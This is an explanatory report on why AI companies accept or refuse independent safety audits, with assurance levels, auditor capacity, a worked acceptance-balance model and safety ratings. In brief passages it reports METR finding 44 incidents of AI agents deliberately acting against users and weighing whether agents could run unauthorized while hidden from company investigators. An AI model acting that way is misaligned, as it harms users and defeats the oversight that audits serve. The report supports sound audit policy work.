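# Incentives for AI Companies to Accept Independent Safety Audits

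## What an outside audit of an AI developer is, and who accepts one now

An outside audit of an AI developer is an examination of the company's safety and security work by a third party with access to nonpublic information. A developer here means a company that builds frontier AI systems, which are general-purpose systems at or near the state of the art, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These systems can fail in harmful ways or help criminals attack computer networks, and thieves may try to steal the models. Developers test for these dangers and publish some of the results, usually in a "system card" that accompanies a new model. Customers, insurers, investors and legislators can do little to check a system card, because much of the evidence is confidential and takes expertise to interpret. The company reporting the results also profits from the model's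 release.

Other industries addressed the same difficulty with financial auditors, aircraft certification and product-testing laboratories, often after a disaster and often because the law required it. In AI, outside examination still depends almost entirely on the developer's consent. A company that expects to lose more than it gains from an audit will refuse, or will accept only a shallow one. Anyone designing an audit scheme therefore has to consider why a company would agree to it as well as how much it would uncover.

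### Testing a model, verifying a claim, auditing an organization

Outside assessment is the broadest term and covers any third-party examination of a developer or its systems, however narrow. Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal by researchers from more than two dozen organizations. It divides assessment into evaluation, which measures or characterizes a system or the organization that runs it, and verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training.

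Most outside assessments are tests of a single model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology, tested OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio narrowed its work to fit, then received only four. An independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several outside evaluators have adopted. Even with enough time, such a test covers only one model in one configuration. It doesn't show how the company guards the model or who decides to release it.

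In verification, an auditor checks something the company has asserted. In October 2026, three researchers at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The researchers called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent but not whether its evidence was accurate. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

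That review was an audit, though a very narrow one. In an audit, a third party (the auditor) uses non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims, or to check its practices against a standard. An audit of an organization covers all of the company's systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions, not just a single document or model.

The nearest example so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In passages quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026), METR also concluded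 that the agents of February and March 2026 could not have run inside a company without authorization, at significant scale, and stayed hidden from an active investigation by the company. It added that this could change quickly. METR called the work a pilot. It covered one class of risk and was not a general examination of how the four companies handle security, misuse or release decisions.

The wider view matters because a correct finding about one part can mislead about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. A company may run an internal tool with broader permissions than the public product the auditor examined. It may loosen a filter the week after the test. Two components that are safe separately may be unsafe in combination. The public service may be well defended while the servers that hold the model's weights (the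 numbers that make up the trained model) are exposed to theft.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. To show this difference, Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a four-step scale for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. A high level does not mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could establish with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

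The levels differ mainly in what the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of the company's statements at face value. In METR's 2025 test of GPT-5, for example, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that the answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading. An auditor relying on such answers has little means of catching a false one. At AAL-2 the auditor gathers direct evidence by rerunning a sample of the company's internal tests, reading records of release decisions, interviewing staff in several departments and confirming that the model it examines is the one customers use. It still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it. An AAL-3 auditor may examine anything in the company over several years. An AAL-4 auditor assumes that a well-resourced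 company is trying to cheat, and borrows methods used to verify arms control treaties.

| Level | Duration and access | What the auditor can detect | What can escape the auditor | Rough cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Feasible now |
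| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of model internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in unsampled areas; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and relevant internal communications | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion among several parties; tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
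| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in established cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues report "very high uncertainty" about the costs, and their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on heavy investment that had to begin soon after January 2026. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because it matches the best existing practice, so developers could meet it immediately. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon, because the risks are greater there and AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor's conclusions rest mainly on its own evidence and cover the company's wider practices. They don't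 prescribe more, because each higher level costs more and the right level depends on how much harm a mistaken audit could do.

The scale is a proposal, not a regulator's standard. Several of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that would carry out audits or rely on them. Its authors concede that an engagement at the lowest level, AAL-1, would not count as an audit under some other industries' rules. Buyers and legislators would do well to ask for the level by name, since a company that has passed an AAL-1 review can truthfully call itself audited.

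### Who could carry out the audits

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred full-time staff specialize in auditing AI developers, most of them at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes.

METR is the most prominent of the nonprofits. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, and Brundage and colleagues estimated its staff at 21 to 50 in January 2026. In October 2024, a group of philanthropists committed about $38 million to METR and the research institute RAND together (RAND, 2024). By August 2026, METR alone had reported about $71 million in commitments from the preceding six months, according to AI Engineer's directory entry *AI evaluation and safety research*. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists recruits from leading doctoral programs, but Barnes later said that the organization was struggling to hire enough researchers,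 according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

Apollo Research, which looks for deception and scheming in models, had about 15 to 20 staff at the start of 2026. In November it assigned six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Unless Apollo has grown much since January, this one engagement occupies about a third of its staff. Transluce, another nonprofit, specializes in examining the internal workings of models.

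AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is often mentioned alongside auditors but does not conduct audits. Miles Brundage, the lead author of the AAL proposal and a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 as a think tank for audit standards and policy. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. The $13 million budget comes to roughly $460,000 per person per year, all costs included, which gives some idea of the price of this expertise. Kahn also noted that AI developers lure qualified people away with lucrative offers.

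The largest single team is a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far fewer resources and works through voluntary agreements with developers. Industry sources quoted in Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) described it as "sidelined". However, according to press reports summarized in Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, the White House told OpenAI in June 2026 to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6, partly to give the government time to finish its own testing framework.

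Commercial firms are newer to this work. In February 2025 the US institute, under its earlier name, authorized the data company Scale AI to test models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer for a period with some of the access its staff have. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already had a joint business group. Ordinary security auditors are plentiful, and some developers use them, but their established methods largely don't cover protecting model weights or resisting attacks specific to AI.

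### Which developers take part

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found participation "neither universal nor consistent". The year's incidents drew more companies in, without evening out the differences.

| Developer | Record up to January 2026 | Additions by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Continuing work with outside organizations and government institutes | Gave METR internal models for the *Frontier Risk Report*; admitted outside investigators after a security incident; announced embedded assessors; signed the White House accord |
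| Anthropic | Continuing work with outside organizations and government institutes | Gave METR internal models; appointed embedded evaluators from Accenture and METR; signed the accord |
| Google | Used outside parties, often without naming them | Gave METR internal models; called for government-overseen audits; signed the accord |
| Meta | Variable engagement; had not signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Gave METR internal models; signed the accord |
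| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Variable engagement | Signed the accord; not among the developers in METR's risk assessments |
| Amazon | Published details of some outside evaluations | Ran a pilot risk assessment with METR |
| Chinese developers | No pre-release testing by third parties known to Brundage and colleagues | Not among the developers in METR's risk assessments or the accord's signatories |

The accord is a voluntary document that six companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. It commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, which could mean anything from a brief review to a deep audit. Signing it is therefore weak evidence that a company takes part in outside audits, and there is almost no other evidence that xAI does. Meta went further during the year, moving from variable engagement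 to giving METR access to its internal models.

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone furthest in accepting outside audits, though not equally far. Six METR researchers have employee-level access at Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and access on that scale could support work at AAL-2. OpenAI named its four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the program looked much more restrictive than the access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

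Brundage and colleagues found one mention of third-party auditing in a risk framework from Shanghai AI Lab. Even if a Chinese developer agreed to an audit, legal restrictions could prevent a foreign auditor from doing it. Chinese law requires companies to store "important data" locally and to seek approval before sending it abroad, and American export controls and investment reviews can block exchanges in the other direction.

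### Who sets the terms

Even the most willing developers decide whether an examination takes place, when it starts, and what the outsiders see. A policy specialist at the nonprofit Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. They may also need the company's consent to publish. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require outside organizations to get written approval before publishing and to keep the terms of the agreement confidential. OpenAI said that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on results. Both assurances may be sound, but readers of the published assessment cannot tell what the review removed.

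Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". That power comes mainly from their control over access to future models. A developer can release a model without any particular outside organization, but an organization that specializes in unreleased models has little to examine once a developer stops inviting it. Brundage and colleagues infer that assessors may feel pressure to soften or withhold findings that would endanger future access. METR has disclosed that its own work with non-public models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. A voluntary audit scheme has to make the audit attractive to the company while leaving the auditor free to reach conclusions the company will dislike.

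## Working out why a company accepts or refuses

A company weighing a voluntary audit compares what it expects to gain with what it expects to lose. It accepts only if the difference, its acceptance balance, is positive. Executives may never write this balance down, and outsiders can only estimate it. The estimate is still useful because companies refuse for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another.

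### The terms of the balance

An audit can help a company increase sales and avoid incidents. Some customers hesitate to buy a system whose risks they cannot judge, and *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes uncertainty about AI risk as a major barrier to adoption by businesses. It notes that some suppliers have offered customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover losses of any size, to keep up their sales. If an auditor finds a serious fault in time, the company can also fix it and avoid the lawsuits, emergency repairs and lost customers that an incident would bring.

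Against these gains stand three costs:

- **Fees and staff time.** Besides the auditor's fee, which could be $1 million or more at AAL-2, the company must pay the engineers who assemble records, answer questions and set up secure access.
- **Leaked secrets.** An auditor who sees training methods or security arrangements could lose them or pass them on. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers of the business and penetration testers (specialists who attack a network to find its weak points). Careful terms keep this cost down but don't remove it.
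- **An adverse finding.** This is an audit result that reveals a serious fault or a false claim. Once it is public, customers may leave and injured parties may use it in court. The expected cost is the chance of such a finding multiplied by the loss when it comes out.

The whole sum is therefore:

acceptance balance = extra sales + (chance of a serious fault × chance that the fault causes an incident × cost of the incident) − fees and staff time − leaks − (chance of a serious fault × loss on publication)

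The table applies it to an example company. All of its numbers are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sales | | +20 |
| Incidents avoided | 0.2 × 0.1 × 300 | +6 |
| Fees and staff time | | −10 |
| Leaked secrets | | −5 |
| Adverse finding | 0.2 × 200 | −40 |
| **Acceptance balance** | | **−29** |

The example assumes that the auditor is independent and would find any serious fault, that the company would fix it, and that the finding would become public. Under these assumptions, the company refuses the audit.

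Most of the deficit comes from the difference between what a serious fault costs the company if an auditor finds it and what it costs if nobody looks. If nobody looks, the fault has a one-in-ten chance of causing an incident that year, at a cost of 300, so the expected cost is 30. If an auditor finds it, the company loses 200 for certain, almost seven times as much.

The company's decision therefore depends heavily on its confidence in its own systems. If it knew it had no serious fault, its balance would be 20 − 15 = +5 and it would accept. If it knew it had one, the balance would be −165. At the example's 0.2 chance of a fault, the expected balance is −29. It becomes positive only when the chance of a fault falls below about 3%, so a voluntary scheme with these costs would attract mainly companies already confident of passing.

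It would also attract companies that had found an undemanding auditor. Suppose the audit catches only one serious fault in ten, and customers, who can't tell the difference, reward the company just as much. The expected cost of an adverse finding drops from 40 to 4, and the gain from incidents avoided drops from 6 to 0.6. The balance is now +1.6, so the company accepts. On these numbers, it will agree to any audit that catches fewer than about 15% of serious faults.

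The next table shows how far each number would have to move, with the others unchanged, before the example company became indifferent.

| Term | Base value | Value at which the balance reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sales | 20 | 49 |
| Chance of a serious fault | 0.2 | about 0.03 |
| Chance that an unfound fault causes an incident | 0.1 | about 0.58 |
| Cost of an incident to the company | 300 | 1,750 |
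| Fees and staff time | 10 | none (balance is −19 even at zero) |
| Leaked secrets | 5 | none (balance is −24 even at zero) |
| Loss when a fault is published | 200 | 55 |

This company would still refuse the audit if either a government paid the whole bill or the auditor guaranteed perfect secrecy for the company's methods. Even both together would leave the balance at −14.

The sum treats a 10% chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 10, but many companies dislike uncertainty for its own sake. Tomei and colleagues account for this by subtracting a penalty from the expected value. The penalty is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the outcomes vary, multiplied by a number for the company's dislike of risk. In the example, the penalty makes an audit less attractive, because the company would exchange a 2% chance of losing 300 (a standard deviation of about 42) for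 a 20% chance of losing 200 (a standard deviation of 80). If the dislike of risk is 0.1 (also invented), the balance falls by a further 3.8, to about −33. The effect reverses if the company fears a much larger incident. If it could lose 1,000, the standard deviation without an audit is 140, and the audit makes the company's future more predictable, as insurance would. Tomei and colleagues warn that enthusiasm for AI can lead companies to underestimate how much outcomes vary, and so to undervalue this protection.

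### The argument that silence forces disclosure

So far, refusing an audit has seemed to carry no penalty. In 1981, two economists separately argued that staying silent should seriously harm a seller, because customers ought to suspect any seller who does so. Economists call the result unraveling.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used boxes of apples to explain what buyers infer when a seller withholds information. A box holds zero to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. The seller may say nothing but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible customer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven and charged more. If there is no label, the customer concludes that the box is empty, so the seller does best by stating the true number.

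The same reasoning applies to three developers. Suppose customers who knew the quality of each would pay the strong developer 100, the middling developer 80 and the weak developer 60 (invented figures again, in millions of dollars a year). If all three stay silent, customers pay each of them the average, 80. The strong developer can get 100 by proving its quality, so it does. Customers now know that a silent developer is middling or weak, and pay it only 70. The middling developer then discloses too, because it can get 80 by doing so. Only the weak developer stays silent, and customers pay it 60, the same as if it had disclosed.

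*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same conclusion by modeling a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", assuming the worst about whatever the salesman withholds, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

In the acceptance balance, this suspicion affects extra sales, the difference between what the company sells after an audit and what it sells after refusing one. The more customers punish refusal, the larger that difference. If suspicion raised extra sales from 20 to above 49, the example company would accept without any change in the law. Grossman studied the question partly because some people wanted laws to compel disclosure. His result holds even for a monopolist, and it suggests that such laws add little where sellers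 cannot lie and checking costs nothing.

### Why companies can stay silent anyway

Those two conditions are hard to meet. Grossman limited his argument to facts that anyone can check cheaply after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasted them with a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient might need four years of medical training to appreciate. Evidence about an AI model's safety is more like the doctor's research than the diamond's weight. An audit can let customers rely on such evidence, but the company has to pay for the audit.

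Even a moderate cost can stop the unraveling. Suppose each of the three developers must pay 15 to prove its quality, the same as the example company's fees and leaks. The strong developer still discloses, because it keeps 100 − 15 = 85, more than it could earn by staying silent. The middling developer would keep only 65 after disclosing, while customers pay 70 to a developer that is either middling or weak. It therefore stays silent, which lets the weak developer also collect 70, 10 more than its quality is worth. *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) and *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) added such costs to the theory. In Verrecchia's model, the cost creates a cutoff above which managers disclose news and below which they withhold it, and a higher cost raises the cutoff.

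A company may also have nothing to disclose. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model can detect concealment, which amounts to being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. He explained that investors cannot be sure the manager has any such information. For example, there might be six developers, two at each of the three levels of quality, and only one in each pair has evidence it could show. The strong and middling developers with evidence disclose it. The silent group then consists of one strong developer, one middling one and both weak ones, with an average value of 75. The weak developer with evidence therefore gains by hiding it, even though disclosure is free, because it earns 75 instead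 of 60.

AI auditors are scarce, so a company that has never had an audit can plausibly claim that it couldn't get one. If auditors were easier to hire, audits would be easier to arrange and a company's silence would be more suspicious.

Later theorists have kept these obstacles in their models. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models a share market in which investors have private information. Managers in the model disclose only sufficiently good news, both when disclosure is costly and when investors doubt that the manager knows anything. More public information can lead managers to disclose more, though one might expect it to replace what they say.

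Customers also have limited attention. In a variant of his model, Milgrom let the buyer absorb only some of the salesman's data. The salesman then reports the most favorable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item reported. Similarly, if a developer ran fifty tests and readers will study only five, it can report the five most favorable results in its system card. Customers as wary as Milgrom's buyer would assume that the other results were no better than the worst of those five.

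Real people seem to be less wary of silence than the unraveling argument assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. If the theory were right, every sender with a 2 or above would reveal it and every receiver would treat silence as a 1. Senders did reveal favorable numbers, but they withheld unfavorable ones, and many receivers were not skeptical enough of silence. Senders who expected higher guesses after silence withheld more, and they had good reason to, since senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average.

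Receivers trusted too much when they didn't get repeated feedback. A player who learns the hidden number after each round can discover that silence usually means a low number. An AI developer's customers get far less feedback. In the running example, only one in ten unfound faults causes an incident in a given year, so most customers who trusted a faulty company see no sign that they were wrong. A column on VoxEU, an economics policy site, argues that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. For audits, that might mean publishing a list of which developers have been audited, at what assurance level, and which have refused.

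Some evidence from outside the laboratory contradicts the theory's prediction that the best performers disclose first. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarizes research which found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, while schools in the middle were the most likely. The restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings also did not disclose them. A plausible reason is that an organization with an excellent reputation gains little from offering more proof and may look insecure if it does. By this reasoning, a famous developer could refuse an audit without alarming anyone. Schools and restaurants differ from AI developers, but the pattern suggests that refusal is not a sure sign of poor safety.

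### Harm that falls on outsiders

The balance so far includes only the company's own gains and losses, but an AI incident may mostly hurt people who never dealt with the company. Tomei and colleagues observe that a company's expected return leaves out such harm unless someone deliberately includes it. Suppose an incident costs the example company 300 and costs outsiders another 3,000 (an invented figure). The audit would then reduce outsiders' expected losses by 0.2 × 0.1 × 3,000 = 60. Adding this to the company's −29 gives a combined gain of 31, but the company still refuses because its own balance is negative.

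The case for pressing a company to disclose is weaker when its product doesn't harm outsiders. Jovanovic concluded that a free market produces more disclosure than is good for society, and that the best policy would be to subsidize sales made without disclosure. Sellers spend money to prove their quality, and part of what each one gains is business that would have gone to another seller. He cautioned that his results seem to depend on special features of the model, particularly its assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent anything. The model also leaves out the most important purpose of a safety audit, which is to get faults fixed before they injure third parties. His work suggests that an audit may not be worth its cost if it only moves customers between equally safe companies.

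### Rivals who do not submit

A company also has to consider what its competitors do during an audit. If it holds back a model for the 20 or more business days that an independent evaluation often needs, a rival has about a month to win its customers.

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models this kind of race. Each company chooses whether to take safety precautions, and a company that skips them works faster. If it works 1.5 times as fast, for instance, it finishes an 18-month project in 12 months. The faster company usually reaches the market first and wins most of the reward, unless its system causes a disaster. For some levels of risk, the companies would do better overall if they all took precautions, but each has reason to skip them.

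In the model, auditors change this outcome by catching careless companies and slowing them down. This works because audits in the model are mandatory, whereas a voluntary audit does not slow a rival that refuses one. Rewarding auditors also did less good when Bova et al. reduced the number of AI companies from 50 to about 10, and the frontier has fewer leading developers than that. These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of how developers behave.

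An audit can also benefit a company's rivals. When an audit finds one developer's safeguards sound, customers may conclude that advanced AI in general is safe to use, and some of them will buy from a rival. In the example, if a delayed release costs the company 10 and rivals collect 8 of the 20 in extra sales, the balance drops from −29 to −47.

Competition can also push a company to accept an audit once enough others have. If most of a developer's rivals have passed one, customers will be less willing to excuse its refusal, and it will stand to gain more sales by accepting. The first few companies are harder to persuade. One solution is for several to submit together, as four developers did for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. Because all four took part, none gave the others much of an advantage, although companies outside the group could still have benefited.

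### Reasons not to look

A company that would have to publish a fault may prefer never to find it. The example company expects to lose 6 a year from faults that nobody has found. If it searches for them and must publish what it finds, it expects to lose 40. Searching makes it 34 worse off even before it pays for the search. If it could search in private and repair what it found, the search would be worth up to 6.

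A rule that makes companies publish every fault they know of, but does not require them to look for faults, can therefore leave everyone less informed. It also preserves the excuse Dye identified, since a company that has never looked can truthfully say it has nothing to report. Companies have more reason to look when disclosure is voluntary, because they can publish good results and withhold bad ones. Customers then see a flattering selection of results, but the company at least learns about its own faults and may fix them.

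Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, modeled a sender who decides how much evidence to gather and may then pay a third party to certify it. When the sender chooses what to learn, the audience does better if certification costs something than if it is free, and better if it cannot watch the sender gather evidence. The model is abstract and does not concern AI, so it does not justify expensive or secret audits. But it suggests that anyone who wants to make certification cheaper, or to make companies announce every test, should first ask how companies will change what they test.

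Two kinds of rule address deliberate ignorance more directly. One requires companies to look for faults. The other gives them time to fix a fault before the finding is published, so they have less to lose by knowing about it.

### Finding the term to change

Choosing a measure starts with estimating each cost for the company and finding the largest. Rough estimates are enough, because the order of the costs matters more than their exact size. The company's behavior can suggest which cost is largest, and the table pairs these clues with measures that act on each obstacle.

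| Main obstacle | Behavior that suggests it | Measures that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from an adverse finding | Accepts private reviews but resists publication | Time to repair before publication; legal protection for audited companies |
| Leaked secrets | Shares documents but refuses access to model internals or training records | Inspection on the company's premises; strict confidentiality agreements for a small part of the audit team |
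| Fees and staff time | Agrees when someone else pays or when the audit is short | Subsidies; one audit that satisfies many customers |
| Time lost to rivals | Agrees only if its competitors do | Joint audits; a requirement that covers every developer |
| Gains too small to justify even modest costs | Shows little interest on any terms | Purchasing rules, investor pressure or insurance discounts that reward audited companies |

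A second invented company shows why the reason for a refusal has to be diagnosed before choosing an incentive. It has the same sales gain, incident cost and fees as the example company, but only a 0.02 chance of a serious fault. Its main advantage is a secret training method, and it puts the expected cost of leaks at 30. Its balance is 20 + 0.6 − 10 − 30 − 4 = −23.4, close to the example company's −29. Eliminating the loss from an adverse finding would raise the example company's balance to +11, but the second company's only to −19.4. Confidentiality terms that cut the second company's leak cost from 30 to 5 would raise its balance to +1.6. The example company's leak cost is already only 5, so it would refuse even if that fell to zero.

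Once the largest term is clear, the next step is to check how a proposed measure reduces it. The expected cost of an adverse finding falls if the loss per finding falls, if the company has fewer faults, or if the auditor misses more of them. A company may be equally happy with any of these. The example company's balance rises to +1.6 with an auditor who misses nine faults in ten, which leaves nearly all the faults in place. It reaches the same figure if the company's own staff find and fix nine faults in ten before a thorough audit begins. The second figure leaves out the cost of that work and the incidents it prevents.

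The last step is to recalculate the balance with the measure in place, because one measure may not be enough. Halving the example company's loss on publication from 200 to 100 removes the largest part of its deficit but leaves the balance at −9. A purchasing rule that added 10 in sales would then bring it to +1.

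## Reputational pressure from ratings, incidents and pledges

A developer known for refusing audits may lose sales, which makes accepting one more attractive. But an audit could expose a serious fault, and the prospect of losing sales over that fault is the largest cost in the example company's balance. Ratings, press coverage and public pledges can therefore push a company toward an audit or away from one, depending on whether they add more to the sales lost by refusing or to those lost when a fault becomes known.

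### Who can make refusal costly

The example counts only customers' reactions. Suppose a public register shows that the example company has refused an audit, and the company loses 15 in sales as a result (an invented figure, in millions of dollars a year). Accepting an audit now brings in 35 more than refusing, up from 20, and the balance rises from −29 to −14. The company still refuses, and would become indifferent only if the lost sales reached 29.

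Staff and recruits can also punish a developer, because it depends on a few researchers who can easily find other work. In 2024 Jan Leike, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said publicly that the company had not kept its promise to spend 20% of its computing power on safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then repeated the promise and announced that a US government institute would get early access to the next model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The order of events suggests that the criticism mattered, but doesn't prove it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that the leading companies were "gaming with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The same month, David Robinson, a key figure on OpenAI's safety systems team, quit and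 criticized the company in *The Atlantic*, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

Politicians have stronger tools than either group. A government can delay a model's release, open an investigation or pass a law, so a developer may accept an audit mainly to avoid those measures.

### What the ratings measure

To put reputational pressure on companies, a rating must compare them on the same terms, reach people who will act on it, and show plainly which companies refused to take part. The best-known attempt is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year with the stated aim of creating reputational pressure.

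For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Most of the evidence came from documents the companies had published, and the institute used press reports and a 35-question survey to fill gaps. Seven outside experts used absolute standards to grade the domains they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades into an overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is zero. The table compares the results with those of the July and December 2025 editions.

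| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 |

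These scores make companies easy to compare, but outside assessment has little effect on them. Only three of the 37 indicators concern it: independent review of the company's own safety tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. The institute's entry for independent review is "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. All three indicators belong to the risk assessment domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. A company could therefore refuse all outside assessment and still rank near the top. If Anthropic's risk assessment grade fell from C+ to F, for example, its overall score would drop from 2.66 to about 2.28, level with OpenAI in second place.

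The penalty for refusing to take part is just as small. The report names Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI as companies that did not answer the institute's survey. Z.ai answered and scored 0.88, while Alibaba scored 0.87. The two companies differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it offers little evidence that answering improves a company's score.

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and often cannot distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions business readers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Companies that dislike their grades can also object to the criteria. For example, one indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now, which is a political position as much as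 a safety practice.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, gives narrower ratings, which cover the safety framework in which a company states what dangers it will look for and how it will respond. Its first ratings, in 2024, covered six companies and gave xAI zero out of five. Its founder, Siméon Campos, said in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that the ratings would "fill a hole" until governments made such assessments themselves. By July 2025 SaferAI was using 65 criteria. A company scored 0% on a criterion that its framework didn't mention and 100% for exemplary measures, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic came first with 35%, followed by OpenAI (33%), Meta (22%), Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (18%). Campos said Google did some good safety research but made few firm commitments in its policies.

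*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) extended this kind of assessment to 12 companies, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It gives a supporting quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores, so companies can see what to improve. However, a company can raise most of its scores by writing a better document, without letting outsiders check whether staff follow it.

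Researchers can test a released model without its developer's consent, so refusal matters less. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes one such test, in which the research organization FAR.AI compared four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make each one help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. But researchers learn nothing from such tests about unreleased models or how the company decides what to release.

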